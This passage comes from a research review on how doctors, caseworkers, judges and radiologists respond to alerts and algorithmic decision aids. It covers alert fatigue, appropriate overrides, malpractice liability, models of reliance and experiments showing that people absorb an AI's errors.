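Other evidence on desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. But *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found no significant change in how often doctors accepted alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Doctors accepted between 60 and 66 per cent of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. The system issued only 2,361 of them in that time, so most doctors probably saw them too rarely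 to get used to them.

### How many overrides are justified

High override rates are a sign of fatigue only if doctors are dismissing alerts they should have followed. Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, doctors overrode 73 per cent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers examined overrides of these and other medication alerts and judged about 60 per cent of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied greatly by type of alert.

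| What the alert was about | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| A duplicate drug | 98% |
| An allergy | 96.5% |
| Switching to a drug on the hospital's approved list | 82.5% |
| An interaction between drugs | 62% |
| A change because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| A change because of poor kidney function | 2.2% |

Nearly all the allergy alerts at this hospital were useless, but a doctor who thought the same of the kidney alerts would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

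*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, including the study of this hospital. Override rates ranged from 46 to 96 per cent. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 63 to 100 per cent for allergy alerts and from 0 to 95 per cent for drug interactions.

Differences in reviewers' standards probably explain part of the range for interactions. In some of the studies, reviewers accepted a doctor's promise to monitor the patient as a good reason for an override. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) was stricter and counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk, however rare the harm.

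That study looked at intensive-care doctors who had dismissed an alert by choosing "Inaccurate warning" from a list of reasons. This is unusually direct evidence about whether doctors see alerts as counterproductive, because these doctors were claiming that the alert itself was wrong. Reviewers judged the override appropriate in 61 of 93 cases across the three most important kinds of alert: 40 of 48 about allergies, 21 of 30 about doses and none of the 15 about interactions. The doctors may have thought that close monitoring in intensive care made those interactions safe. The sample is small and selective, since doctors gave this reason for only 1 per cent of their overrides.

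Accepting an alert can be a mistake too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) reviewed 382 alerts about 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 were clinically relevant. Doctors did not override 182 of the alerts, and at least 154 of those were clinically irrelevant. A hospital that treats a rising acceptance rate as success may be counting such cases as improvements.

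### Aids that seem to add nothing

Clinicians may also dismiss an aid because they believe they already know what result it would give. Richardson (2021), in *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 12 emergency clinicians in New York about a tool for suspected pulmonary embolism. The tool opens when a clinician orders a test for an embolism. It estimates the likelihood of an embolism using Wells' criteria, a seven-item score, and steers clinicians toward a blood test instead of a CT scan for low-risk patients.

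The clinicians described six barriers. Most relevant here, they thought they already took the criteria into account. One reported having "done the scoring in my head". They also mentioned time pressure, fear of missing an embolism, and pressure from patients and colleagues. Some pointed out that the criteria omit known risk factors, such as contraceptive pills. Others did not realise that the patient's risk before a scan affects how to interpret the result.

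Users said they dismissed the tool mainly because they found it of little use, not because it took time. But they also stressed that removing even one extra click was important, so time may have mattered more than they thought.

The clinicians were probably too confident that they did not need the tool. The seven items in Wells' criteria carry different weights and are hard to memorise. In a survey Richardson cites, 89.6 per cent of clinicians said they always or mostly used a simpler rule for ankle injuries, but only 30.9 per cent could correctly name its four components. Reviews have also found that using Wells' criteria reduces CT scans by 25 per cent without more missed embolisms. But the complaint about omitted risk factors had some basis. In another study, 39 per cent of the scans that departed from guidelines were of patients with a risk factor that the usual rules do not include.

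### How poor alerts discredit useful ones

In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a report for an American health agency, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) warn that irrelevant alerts may lead people to dismiss beneficial ones. This can happen even when doctors act sensibly, because they have to decide whether to read an alert before they know what it contains.

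Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts in identical boxes and needs 20 seconds to read each one. She thinks finding a useful alert is worth two minutes of her time.

| Alerts | Number | Useful | Reading time per useful alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 90 | 3 | 10 minutes |
| Kidney function | 10 | 8 | 25 seconds |
| All | 100 | 11 | 3 minutes |

If she can tell allergy alerts from kidney alerts at a glance, she should skip the allergy alerts and read the kidney alerts, which means missing three useful alerts. If she can't, reading them all is more trouble than she thinks it is worth, so she skips them all and misses 11 useful ones. The allergy alerts have then made the kidney alerts useless to her, even though the kidney alerts haven't changed. Different headings on the boxes might not help, because she may close a box out of habit before reading its heading.

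Recent data on allergy alerts suggest that many doctors respond this way. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9 per cent of them. Many of these overrides were probably justified, since in 52 per cent of alerts the patient had received the same drug after the hospital recorded the allergy. But doctors also overrode 98.8 per cent of alerts when there was no record that the patient had ever received the drug, and 98.5 per cent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions.

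If doctors had been weighing each alert, these rates should have differed more. They did differ for the painkiller alerts, of which doctors accepted 40 per cent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96 per cent (calculated by subtraction) when the patient had not. Physicians at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that clinicians often expect the false alerts and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss them. But nobody reviewed the individual overrides, and 90 per cent of the alerts concerned a different drug from the one on the patient's allergy list, so doctors may have judged correctly that most of the apparently serious alerts were harmless too.

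Kidney alerts provide a better test because more of them deserve attention. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a system in which 4,120 of 197,288 alerts, or 2 per cent, concerned the kidneys. Doctors overrode 78 per cent of these, and reviewers judged only 29 per cent of a sample of the overrides appropriate. Doctors who had received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5 per cent, compared with an average of 70 per cent for the rest. These results are consistent with useful alerts getting lost among poor ones, but the doctors may also have disagreed with the advice or not known how to adjust the doses.

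The closest thing to direct evidence is a small review of patient records on interactions with the blood thinner warfarin, cited by Ancker and colleagues. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

Staff may avoid using a system that produces many alerts. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, can check each dose against a stored library of safe limits, but nurses can often bypass the library. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found that sites with more alerts tended to use the library less. The correlation was weak (−0.24), and it does not show that the alerts caused nurses to bypass the library.

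Staff respond differently to alerts that look different. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. The system stopped 97 per cent of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54 per cent of those with a warning and 1 per cent of those with a reminder. The mandatory alerts may have left doctors little choice, but the gap between warnings and reminders suggests that doctors can ignore a large number of reminders without dismissing other alerts.

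If poor alerts make people distrust useful ones, removing the poor ones should improve how people respond to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant alerts and saw its pharmacists' override rate fall from 93 to 86 per cent. But the rate could have fallen without any change in behaviour. If half of the original alerts were irrelevant, and the pharmacists overrode all of those and 86 per cent of the others, the overall rate would have been 93 per cent before the change and 86 per cent after it. To find out whether the pharmacists had begun to take useful alerts more seriously, the hospital would have to compare their responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the change.

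## How professional aims, reputation and liability affect reliance

A professional may find even an accurate aid with few false alarms counterproductive because her goal differs from the one it serves, she expects patients or colleagues to think less of her for using it, or she resents it as one more change from management. Legal liability can instead lead her to follow advice she thinks is wrong, if she expects more blame for an error after rejecting the aid's advice than after following it.

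### Aids with a different aim

Suppose a caseworker at a job centre must choose which of two clients gets the last place on a training course. An algorithm estimates that the first client has an 80 per cent chance of still being out of work in a year, and the second a 50 per cent chance. The course would lower these chances to 75 and 30 per cent. A ranking by risk puts the first client on top. But if the caseworker wants to get as many people as possible into work, she should choose the second, whose chance of unemployment would fall by 20 points instead of 5. If she wants to help whoever has the worst prospects, she should choose the first. If she disagrees with the ranking, it is because her aims differ, and a more accurate algorithm would not resolve that.

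Danish municipalities have tested an algorithm that uses details such as age, education, income and history of illness to warn job consultants when a person is at high risk of long-term unemployment. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* reports researchers' objection that finding a job is not the only relevant goal for people out of work.

Aims can also diverge in child protection. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score based on administrative data to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. According to research cited in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), the outcome the score predicts did not match the screeners' objective, and they relied more on what they knew of a family's circumstances. That mismatch justifies ignoring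 the score only when the two aims call for different decisions. Child-welfare workers do not object to algorithms in general. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports that child-welfare workers are often frustrated by algorithms that don't account for scarce resources. A recommendation to place a child with a specialist foster family is of little use if none is available.

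For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and his colleague Guha spent two years observing meetings and talking to staff at a child welfare agency. The law required caseworkers there to rate each child's mental health needs with a tool called CANS, and the agency also used the ratings to set foster parents' pay. Good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers often inflated the ratings to get foster parents more money.

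The caseworkers' aim was understandable, but inflating the ratings kept raising foster parents' pay and sent children to services they did not need, in a system already short of money. It also made the ratings less accurate, which gave staff another reason to distrust them. Inexperienced caseworkers, however, relied on CANS because they assumed it was objective.

An override rate would reveal none of this, because the caseworkers changed what went into the tool and then followed the result.

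### Advice that looks wrong at first

Some advice hurts performance at first and helps only later. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) studied such advice with a computer game in which players run a kitchen. Players assign the chopping, cooking and plating of four burgers to virtual workers and try to finish in as few time steps as possible. After two rounds the chef leaves, and players play four more rounds with only a sous-chef and a server. The fastest possible time is then 34 steps.

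The researchers used an algorithm to find the single tip that would most improve players' results in the understaffed kitchen. It was "Server should cook twice". Having the server cook a burger frees the sous-chef for other work later, but it takes four more steps. One player noted that the server took 12 steps and the sous-chef only 8. The tip therefore looks like bad advice, and players had also just learned, while the chef was there, to keep the server away from the cooking.

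Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned 1,011 online workers to receive the algorithm's tip, another tip or none. Players who received the algorithm's tip finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, significantly fewer than the other groups, and 19 per cent of them reached the optimum of 34, compared with less than 1 per cent of the others. Players without a tip took four rounds to match the first-round speed of those with the algorithm's tip.

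Yet most players did not follow the tip. Lee and Sinchaisri report in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* that between 24 and 48 per cent did, depending on the round. Another group received the tip that earlier players had most often recommended, "Server should cook once", and 83 to 88 per cent followed it, although it rules out the best strategy. Players did not know whether a tip came from people or an algorithm, so algorithm aversion cannot explain the difference.

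Rejecting the algorithm's tip could be reasonable. A skilled player could finish in 35 steps with the server cooking only once, losing just one step by ignoring the tip. Following it without a good plan could lose a player many more. One player took 38 steps in the first understaffed round, then had the server cook twice in the next, took 48, and complained of missing out on bonuses. Another took 36 steps in each of the first two rounds without the tip, then 38 and 39 with it. The tip worked well for others. One player ignored it for two rounds, taking 38 steps each time, then tried it and finished in 36 and 34.

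Lee and Sinchaisri then ran the game with 60 new players and asked before each understaffed round whether they intended to follow the tip. Some players later called the tip counterintuitive, hard to implement or a cause of bad results. From the second understaffed round onward, these players were less likely than others to say they intended to follow it (correlations between −0.26 and −0.46). The difference was not statistically significant in the first. This suggests that a bad first attempt put them off, though some may have complained about the tip to justify a choice they had already made.

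Players' intentions to follow the tip did not significantly predict whether the server cooked twice until the third understaffed round, and even then the correlation was only 0.29. Some players who seemed to reject the tip had therefore tried to follow it and failed. A hospital could likewise wrongly assume that doctors who depart from a treatment plan chose to reject it.

A tip taken from the best strategy can still be worth rejecting. Bastani and colleagues gave one group of people playing a game the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice", chosen simply because it was a frequent part of the optimal strategy. The tip concerned the end of the game, when players could no longer save much time, and those who received it did worse than those with no tip.

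The players were online workers with a few minutes' practice, and professionals may be more patient with advice or more set in their habits. But delayed benefits are common in professional work too. Bastani and colleagues cite research on doctors who learned from experience to order laboratory tests and scans as early as possible. It is hard to see that ordering early shortens a visit, because many other decisions and hospital crowding also affect the wait.

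### What using an aid does to a professional's standing

A doctor may avoid a useful aid because she thinks it makes her look less competent, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow asked people to read about a consultation and rate the doctor. Students and clinic patients gave the highest ratings for diagnostic ability to the doctor who used no aid, and so did medical students, who will become doctors' colleagues.

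In *Consumer reactions to professionals who use decision aids*, Palmeira and Spassova (2015) suspected that people object only when an aid replaces the expert's judgement. In three online experiments, they described professionals who used their expertise alone, a decision aid alone, or both. Participants did not think less of professionals who used both, and they preferred this approach when they could compare it with expertise alone.

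In *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making* (2025), Yang and colleagues found that practising clinicians rated a physician as less skilled if she used generative AI as her main tool for a decision than if she used none. They also rated her as less skilled if she used the AI to check her own judgement, but the difference was smaller.

These studies measured reactions to written descriptions, and people may care less about a doctor's methods when she is treating them successfully. Most of the results still fit Palmeira and Spassova's explanation. If it is right, a doctor who worries about her reputation has more reason to show that she hasn't handed the decision over to an aid than to avoid the aid altogether. She can show this by overriding it occasionally, which protects her reputation but leaves the patient worse off if the advice was right.

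### Resistance to the introduction of an aid

Staff may also resist an aid because they have been through years of new software and reorganisations. They may have become cynical about change, expecting each project to fail or to serve only management, or they may be tired of it, which researchers call change fatigue. Either attitude could lead them to dismiss an aid before they have seen how well it works.

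In *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?*, Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2024) worked with a Danish unemployment insurance fund to run a randomized trial of an algorithmic tool that helps staff counsel newly unemployed people. They preregistered the hypotheses that the tool would make staff more cynical about change and more tired of it, but found no evidence of either effect.

This is evidence against the idea that professionals resent algorithms on principle, and random assignment makes it stronger evidence on this point than interviews with frustrated staff. But it does not show that introducing an aid is always harmless. Further analyses, not planned in advance, suggested that the overall result might hide small effects or effects that differed with employees' years of service. Cynicism about change is also different from reliance, since an employee can welcome a new tool and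 still ignore it.

The Danish tool also supported a conversation with a client, whereas the caseworkers in Saxena's study had to collect data for CANS and felt it took decisions away from them. Saxena thinks frustration with such tools contributes to high caseworker turnover. If both accounts are right, staff object more to extra work and lost discretion than to a new aid itself.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrides an AI

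The interests discussed so far mostly give professionals reasons to reject an aid, but fear of a lawsuit can give them a reason to follow it. If a radiologist dismisses an AI's warning and the patient comes to harm, the warning becomes evidence against her. Jurors don't see the many times she was right to dismiss a warning.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026) gave 282 people an invented malpractice case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with neurological symptoms, and a radiologist examines a brain scan for bleeding. An AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concludes there is no bleeding. The patient receives a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone with a bleed, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

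Each participant, acting as a mock juror, read one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with its result. The error and the harm were the same in both versions.

| When the radiologist read the scan | Jurors who found a breach of her duty of care |
|---|---|
| Once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
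| Before and after seeing the AI's result | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The 22-percentage-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), though with groups this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. Even with two readings, more than half of the jurors sided with the patient.

In the second version, the radiologist formed her own opinion before seeing the AI's and also looked at the scan twice, and the experiment does not show which of these helped her. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a third version in which she reads the scan twice with the AI's result both times. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may have seen the single reading as passive deference to the machine. This does not fit the case well, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding. Jurors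 may just have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had taken more care.

Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, summarize an earlier experiment by Bernstein's team. Jurors held a radiologist more liable for a missed diagnosis if an AI had flagged the problem, but they were more lenient when they had information about the AI's accuracy. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a publication on managed care, that people tend to think AI is more accurate than it is. If so, they will underestimate how often a radiologist is right to dismiss a flag, which may explain the leniency. If only 14 per cent of an AI's flags are true, as in the invented warning system for a rare complication, a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right.

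The judgments of mock jurors who read a short summary alone are a weak guide to real trials, where jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. According to another AJMC (2026) article, the effect of two readings is unknown when the AI misses the abnormality. Jurors might then see two readings as careful, or as two missed chances to catch the problem.

A radiologist who believes these results has a reason to accept flags she thinks are false. Accepting one usually leads to another scan or a colleague's opinion, which takes time and money but rarely leads to a lawsuit. Agreeing with an AI that misses a problem also seems to offer some protection. In the earlier experiment, jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the problem than when it had flagged it. But neither experiment tested how jurors would treat a radiologist who harmed a patient by accepting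 a false flag, so she can't compare the risks from these results alone.

### When an override costs more than compliance

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this comparison mathematically. In their model, advice changes both what a person believes and what she stands to lose, because a mistake hurts her more if she made it against the advice. Most theories assume that advice affects a decision only by changing beliefs.

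Suppose a mistake costs her 1 unit if she followed the advice and *k* units if she rejected it. She thinks the probability that the advice is wrong is *p*. If she follows it, her expected cost is *p*. If she rejects it, she makes a mistake only when the advice was right, so her expected cost is *k* × (1 − *p*). She therefore does better to reject the advice only if

*p* > *k* × (1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

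If *k* is 1, she rejects advice whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If *k* is 3, she rejects it only when she is more than 75 per cent sure that it is wrong. In ten cases where the advice has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong, she would therefore follow it and make seven mistakes on average, compared with three if she rejected it.

McLaughlin and Spiess use an artificial example to show how such a penalty wastes what a person knows. A judge sees one number about a defendant and an algorithm uses another. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If released, the defendant will reoffend whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail if its number is above one half, and release otherwise. The judge sees this recommendation but not the algorithm's number.

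The next table applies the penalty to both kinds of recommendation and counts jailing a harmless defendant and releasing a dangerous one as equally bad. Without advice, the judge would be wrong in 25 per cent of cases.

| Cost of a mistake made against the advice (*k*) | She rejects advice only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 50% | 12.5% |
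| 2 | 67% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 15.6% |
| 9 | 90% | 20.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 25% |

In this example, a moderate penalty for mistakes made against the advice does little damage, because it changes the judge's decision only when she was unsure. With an unlimited penalty, she never risks going against the advice, so the algorithm in effect decides alone. Here it makes errors as often as she would without it. But if she could reach 80 per cent accuracy on her own and the algorithm only 70, always following its advice would make her decisions worse than if she had never seen it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings even the best-designed recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

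Their general formula also allows one mistake to be worse than the other. Suppose the judge regards releasing a dangerous defendant as four times as bad as jailing a harmless one. She should then release anyone whose risk of reoffending is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If a recommendation of jail makes releasing a dangerous defendant twice as bad for her, and so eight times as bad as jailing a harmless one, she releases only those whose risk is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 8), or 11 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent risk would then go to jail because of the recommendation, even though the judge's estimate of his risk already reflects the information in it.

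The penalty could come from an institution, for instance if overrides trigger audits or public criticism, or from the judge's own feelings. People tend to feel losses from a reference point more strongly than equal gains, and McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a recommendation can become that reference point. An employer could remove the institutional penalty by changing its rules, but not the emotional one.

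Following advice to protect oneself is easy to confuse with misplaced trust, because both look like over-reliance in an experiment that records only the first judgement, the advice and the final decision. But a judge who follows bad advice to protect herself may know that it is probably wrong, so a course on how algorithms fail would not help her. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask for her private estimate of the risk as well as her decision, or test whether she overrides the advice more often when nobody will check.

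McLaughlin and Spiess's model is theoretical and does not estimate the size of *k* in any court or hospital. However, they cite research by Albright that isolates the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and finds that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. If the model is right, an algorithm should less often make the recommendation that people are afraid to reject, and should sometimes make none when it is unsure.

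### When liability discourages the use of an aid

In the model, the professional faces an extra penalty only for mistakes she makes against the advice, which encourages her to follow it. If she is instead equally liable for every mistake, she has an incentive to choose whichever method is more accurate.

Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models physicians who can either confirm an AI's diagnosis quickly or make their own. In his main example, quick confirmation is right 90 per cent of the time and independent diagnosis 95 per cent. Each error costs 2,000 units, so quick confirmation adds an expected loss of 100 units (2,000 × 0.05). But independent diagnosis takes more effort, which is equivalent to a loss of 60 units for the physician. She therefore does better to make her own diagnosis only if she bears more than 60 per cent of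 the cost of errors.

Xiao chose these numbers for illustration, and the result depends on his assumption that quick confirmation is less accurate. If quick confirmation were more accurate, greater liability would give physicians another reason to use it.

An error made with an aid can even harm a professional's reputation more than one made without it. McLaughlin and Spiess do not consider this case, but the same arithmetic applies with a *k* below 1. If a doctor expects twice as much criticism for following a machine's wrong advice as for making her own error, *k* is 0.5, and she will reject advice whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 33 per cent. Half of the advice she rejects could then be right, even if she judges its accuracy correctly.

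Doctors seem unsure which kind of mistake would harm them more. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 498 German physicians, most of them radiologists, conducted in 2021 and early 2022. Liability for errors concerned 82.5 per cent of respondents. Asked who should be responsible for a wrong diagnosis involving AI, 62.7 per cent named physicians, 57.2 per cent manufacturers and 36.7 per cent hospitals (they could choose more than one). Many therefore did not think that following an AI should excuse a doctor. But two-thirds had never used AI professionally, so most were describing fears rather than experience.

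## Why experience with an aid may not correct reliance

Physicians who fear an aid they have never used may not judge it better after using it. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham followed did change their behaviour with use, rejecting fewer of their AI's flags by the second year. But to judge the AI better, they had to find out which flags were right, and a professional's own decisions often prevent her from finding out.

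### The outcome that a decision hides

To learn whether an aid's advice is useful, a professional must compare what happened when she followed it with what would have happened if she had rejected it. If a patient recovers after taking a drug the aid recommended, the advice helped only if he would have stayed ill without the drug. The next table shows what a doctor finds out from one patient.

| The aid's advice | What the doctor does | What she finds out | What stays hidden |
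|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | Gives it | Whether he recovers with it | Whether he would have recovered without it |
| Give the drug | Withholds it | Whether he recovers without it | Whether he would have recovered with it |
| Do a biopsy | Does it | Whether he has cancer | Little, since the result also shows what skipping the biopsy would have meant |
| Do a biopsy | Skips it | Nothing, unless a cancer appears later | Whether he has cancer |

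The doctor cannot tell from one patient whether the aid's advice about the drug was right. She has to compare patients who took it with similar patients who did not, and she can't do that if she always follows the aid. A biopsy can show whether the aid was right about a single patient, but she learns nothing when the aid advises against a biopsy and she agrees.

### A doctor who never finds out which is better

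*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model based on the biopsy case. For each patient in turn, a doctor forms her own judgement, sees the machine's, and decides whether to order a biopsy. At first she doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She always does what seems best for each patient, so she never orders a biopsy just to test the machine. After each biopsy, she correctly revises her belief about the machine. When she doesn't order one, she leaves her belief unchanged, which de Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias.

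This example uses invented numbers that satisfy the model's assumptions. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have cancer. The doctor correctly judges 80 per cent of patients who have it and 80 per cent of those who don't. A better machine would judge 90 per cent of each group correctly, and a worse one 70 per cent. She orders a biopsy if she thinks the chance of cancer is at least 10 per cent. With these numbers, she should follow the machine whenever she thinks it is probably the better kind, and otherwise follow her own judgement.

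Each biopsy that confirms the machine's verdict multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 90 ÷ 70, or 1.29, and each one that contradicts the verdict multiplies them by 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. One error therefore cancels out about 4.4 correct verdicts. The next table shows what she learns from 1,000 patients if the machine is in fact the better kind.

| Whose judgement she follows | Biopsies | Machine was right | Machine was wrong | Correct verdicts per error | Her belief that the machine is better |
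|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 260 | 234 | 26 | 9 | Rises |
| The machine's | 180 | 90 | 90 | 1 | Falls |

When the doctor follows her own judgement, she biopsies some patients whom the machine cleared, and the results show that it was usually right about them. When she follows the machine, she biopsies only the patients it flags, and half of these don't have cancer, because cancer is uncommon. She doesn't biopsy the 810 healthy patients whom the machine correctly cleared, so they don't improve her opinion of it.

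So once the doctor trusts the machine, the evidence she sees begins to count against it. When she goes back to her own judgement, the evidence begins to favour the machine, and she starts to trust it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the condition is rare enough, which in this example means fewer than 33 per cent of patients have it. The doctor keeps overruling a machine that is better than she is, even though she has no bias against machines.

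If the condition is common, she may instead come to trust a machine that is worse than she is. Suppose 80 per cent of patients have a disease, the accuracy figures stay the same, and she operates only if she is at least 80 per cent sure. Among 1,000 patients, the worse machine correctly flags 560 and wrongly flags 60. If she follows it, she sees about nine correct flags for every wrong one and grows more confident that it is better than she is. It also misses 240 patients who have the disease, but she never finds out because she doesn't operate on them. If an early run of errors had made her rely on her own judgement, she would have seen many of these misses and probably learned the truth. Luck therefore partly determines whether she ends up certain that the machine is better or certain that it is worse.

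Giving the machine's errors too much weight, as people may do after seeing an algorithm err, can harm or help her. In the cancer example, if she gives each error a little more than twice the weight it deserves, she ends up convinced that the better machine is worse. In the second example, the same exaggeration stops her from trusting the worse machine.

Both failures disappear if she also learns from the patients she did not act on. In the cancer example, a better machine would clear 820 of the 1,000 patients and a worse one only 660, so the number it clears is evidence of its quality even if nobody checks whether those patients have cancer. By de Véricourt and Gurkan's formula, she would recognise the better machine even if she gave this evidence only 43 per cent of its proper weight. But she has to know how common cancer is and how accurate each kind of machine would be, and few doctors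 who use such software know either.

The model is a proof about an idealised doctor and does not show how often real doctors get stuck this way. It also leaves out missed cancers that are discovered months later. A doctor could learn from these if someone told her about them and she could still find out what the machine had displayed.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

The doctor in the model reasons well about the results she sees, but she doesn't see all of them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians the outcome for every patient, treated or not, and found that most still did not correct the AI's error.

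The researchers recruited 241 people on the online platform Prolific who said they worked as doctors. They excluded those who failed attention checks and analysed the answers of the remaining 223, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either group in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

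| Experiment and AI's label | Patients treated | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, highly sensitive | 89% | 70% | 20% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, less sensitive | 56% | 70% | 20% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, highly sensitive | 78% | 70% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, less sensitive | 37% | 70% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the "less sensitive" patients, because more of the first group received a drug that worked. To detect this, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but she had on average only three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group. Because she trusted the label, she also left some "less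 sensitive" patients untreated. Six or seven more of them would have recovered if she had treated them all.

Even a physician who counted perfectly could not have detected the problem with the labels. The recovery rates among treated patients were based on about 27 people in one group and 17 in the other, too few to rule out a true difference of more than 20 percentage points. If she assumed that the AI had learned from thousands of patients, she had good reason to trust it over her own experience with 60 patients.

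That defence does not apply to the second experiment, where the physicians had plenty of evidence that the drug was useless. They left an average of 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, about 13 of whom would have recovered without the drug. Yet they rated the drug at 47 for this group. Some may have misread the question. The physicians' ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered, so they may have rated how often patients recovered after taking the drug without subtracting how often patients recovered untreated. This can't explain why they rated the drug lower for "less sensitive" patients, who recovered just as often after taking it.

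In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who thought it more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more. Vinas and colleagues did not ask about reliability in the second experiment.

The researchers concede that their results may reflect reasonable deference, since doctors learn to follow established classifications and these physicians knew nothing else about the patients or the AI. The study also had no group that received the same labels from a human source. In the team's earlier experiments, anonymous internet users made the same mistakes, so the problem does not seem limited to physicians.

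### Errors that outlast the aid

If people absorb an aid's errors, taking the aid away will not restore their original judgement. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this by asking participants to diagnose an invented syndrome from images of simulated tissue samples, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave the right answer for most samples but always the wrong one for samples split 40 to 60 in favour of one particular colour.

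None of the participants were recruited as clinicians. The first experiment tested 169 psychology students and showed only that they made more errors on the misleading samples with the AI than without it. The other two tested volunteers from Prolific, some of whom lost access to the AI partway through. The next table gives the error rates on the misleading samples.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Errors | Second phase | Errors |
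|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, AI then no AI (100 people) | With the AI | 35% | Without | 18% |
| Second, never had the AI (99) | Without | 6% | Without | 5% |
| Third, AI then no AI (98) | With the AI | 37% | Without | 33% |
| Third, no AI then AI (99) | Without | 7% | With the AI | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its errors after it was removed. Their error rate halved in the second experiment but barely fell in the third. Participants in the third were also told more clearly when the AI was on or off, so they can hardly have thought it was still advising them.

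Participants could have caught these errors more easily than the physicians could have caught the false labels, because the evidence was on the screen. In the second experiment, 58 per cent of those who used the AI noticed that it made mistakes, as did 81 per cent of all participants in the third. Practice did not protect them either. Those who worked alone first made few errors until they were given the AI, and then made as many as the group that had started with it.

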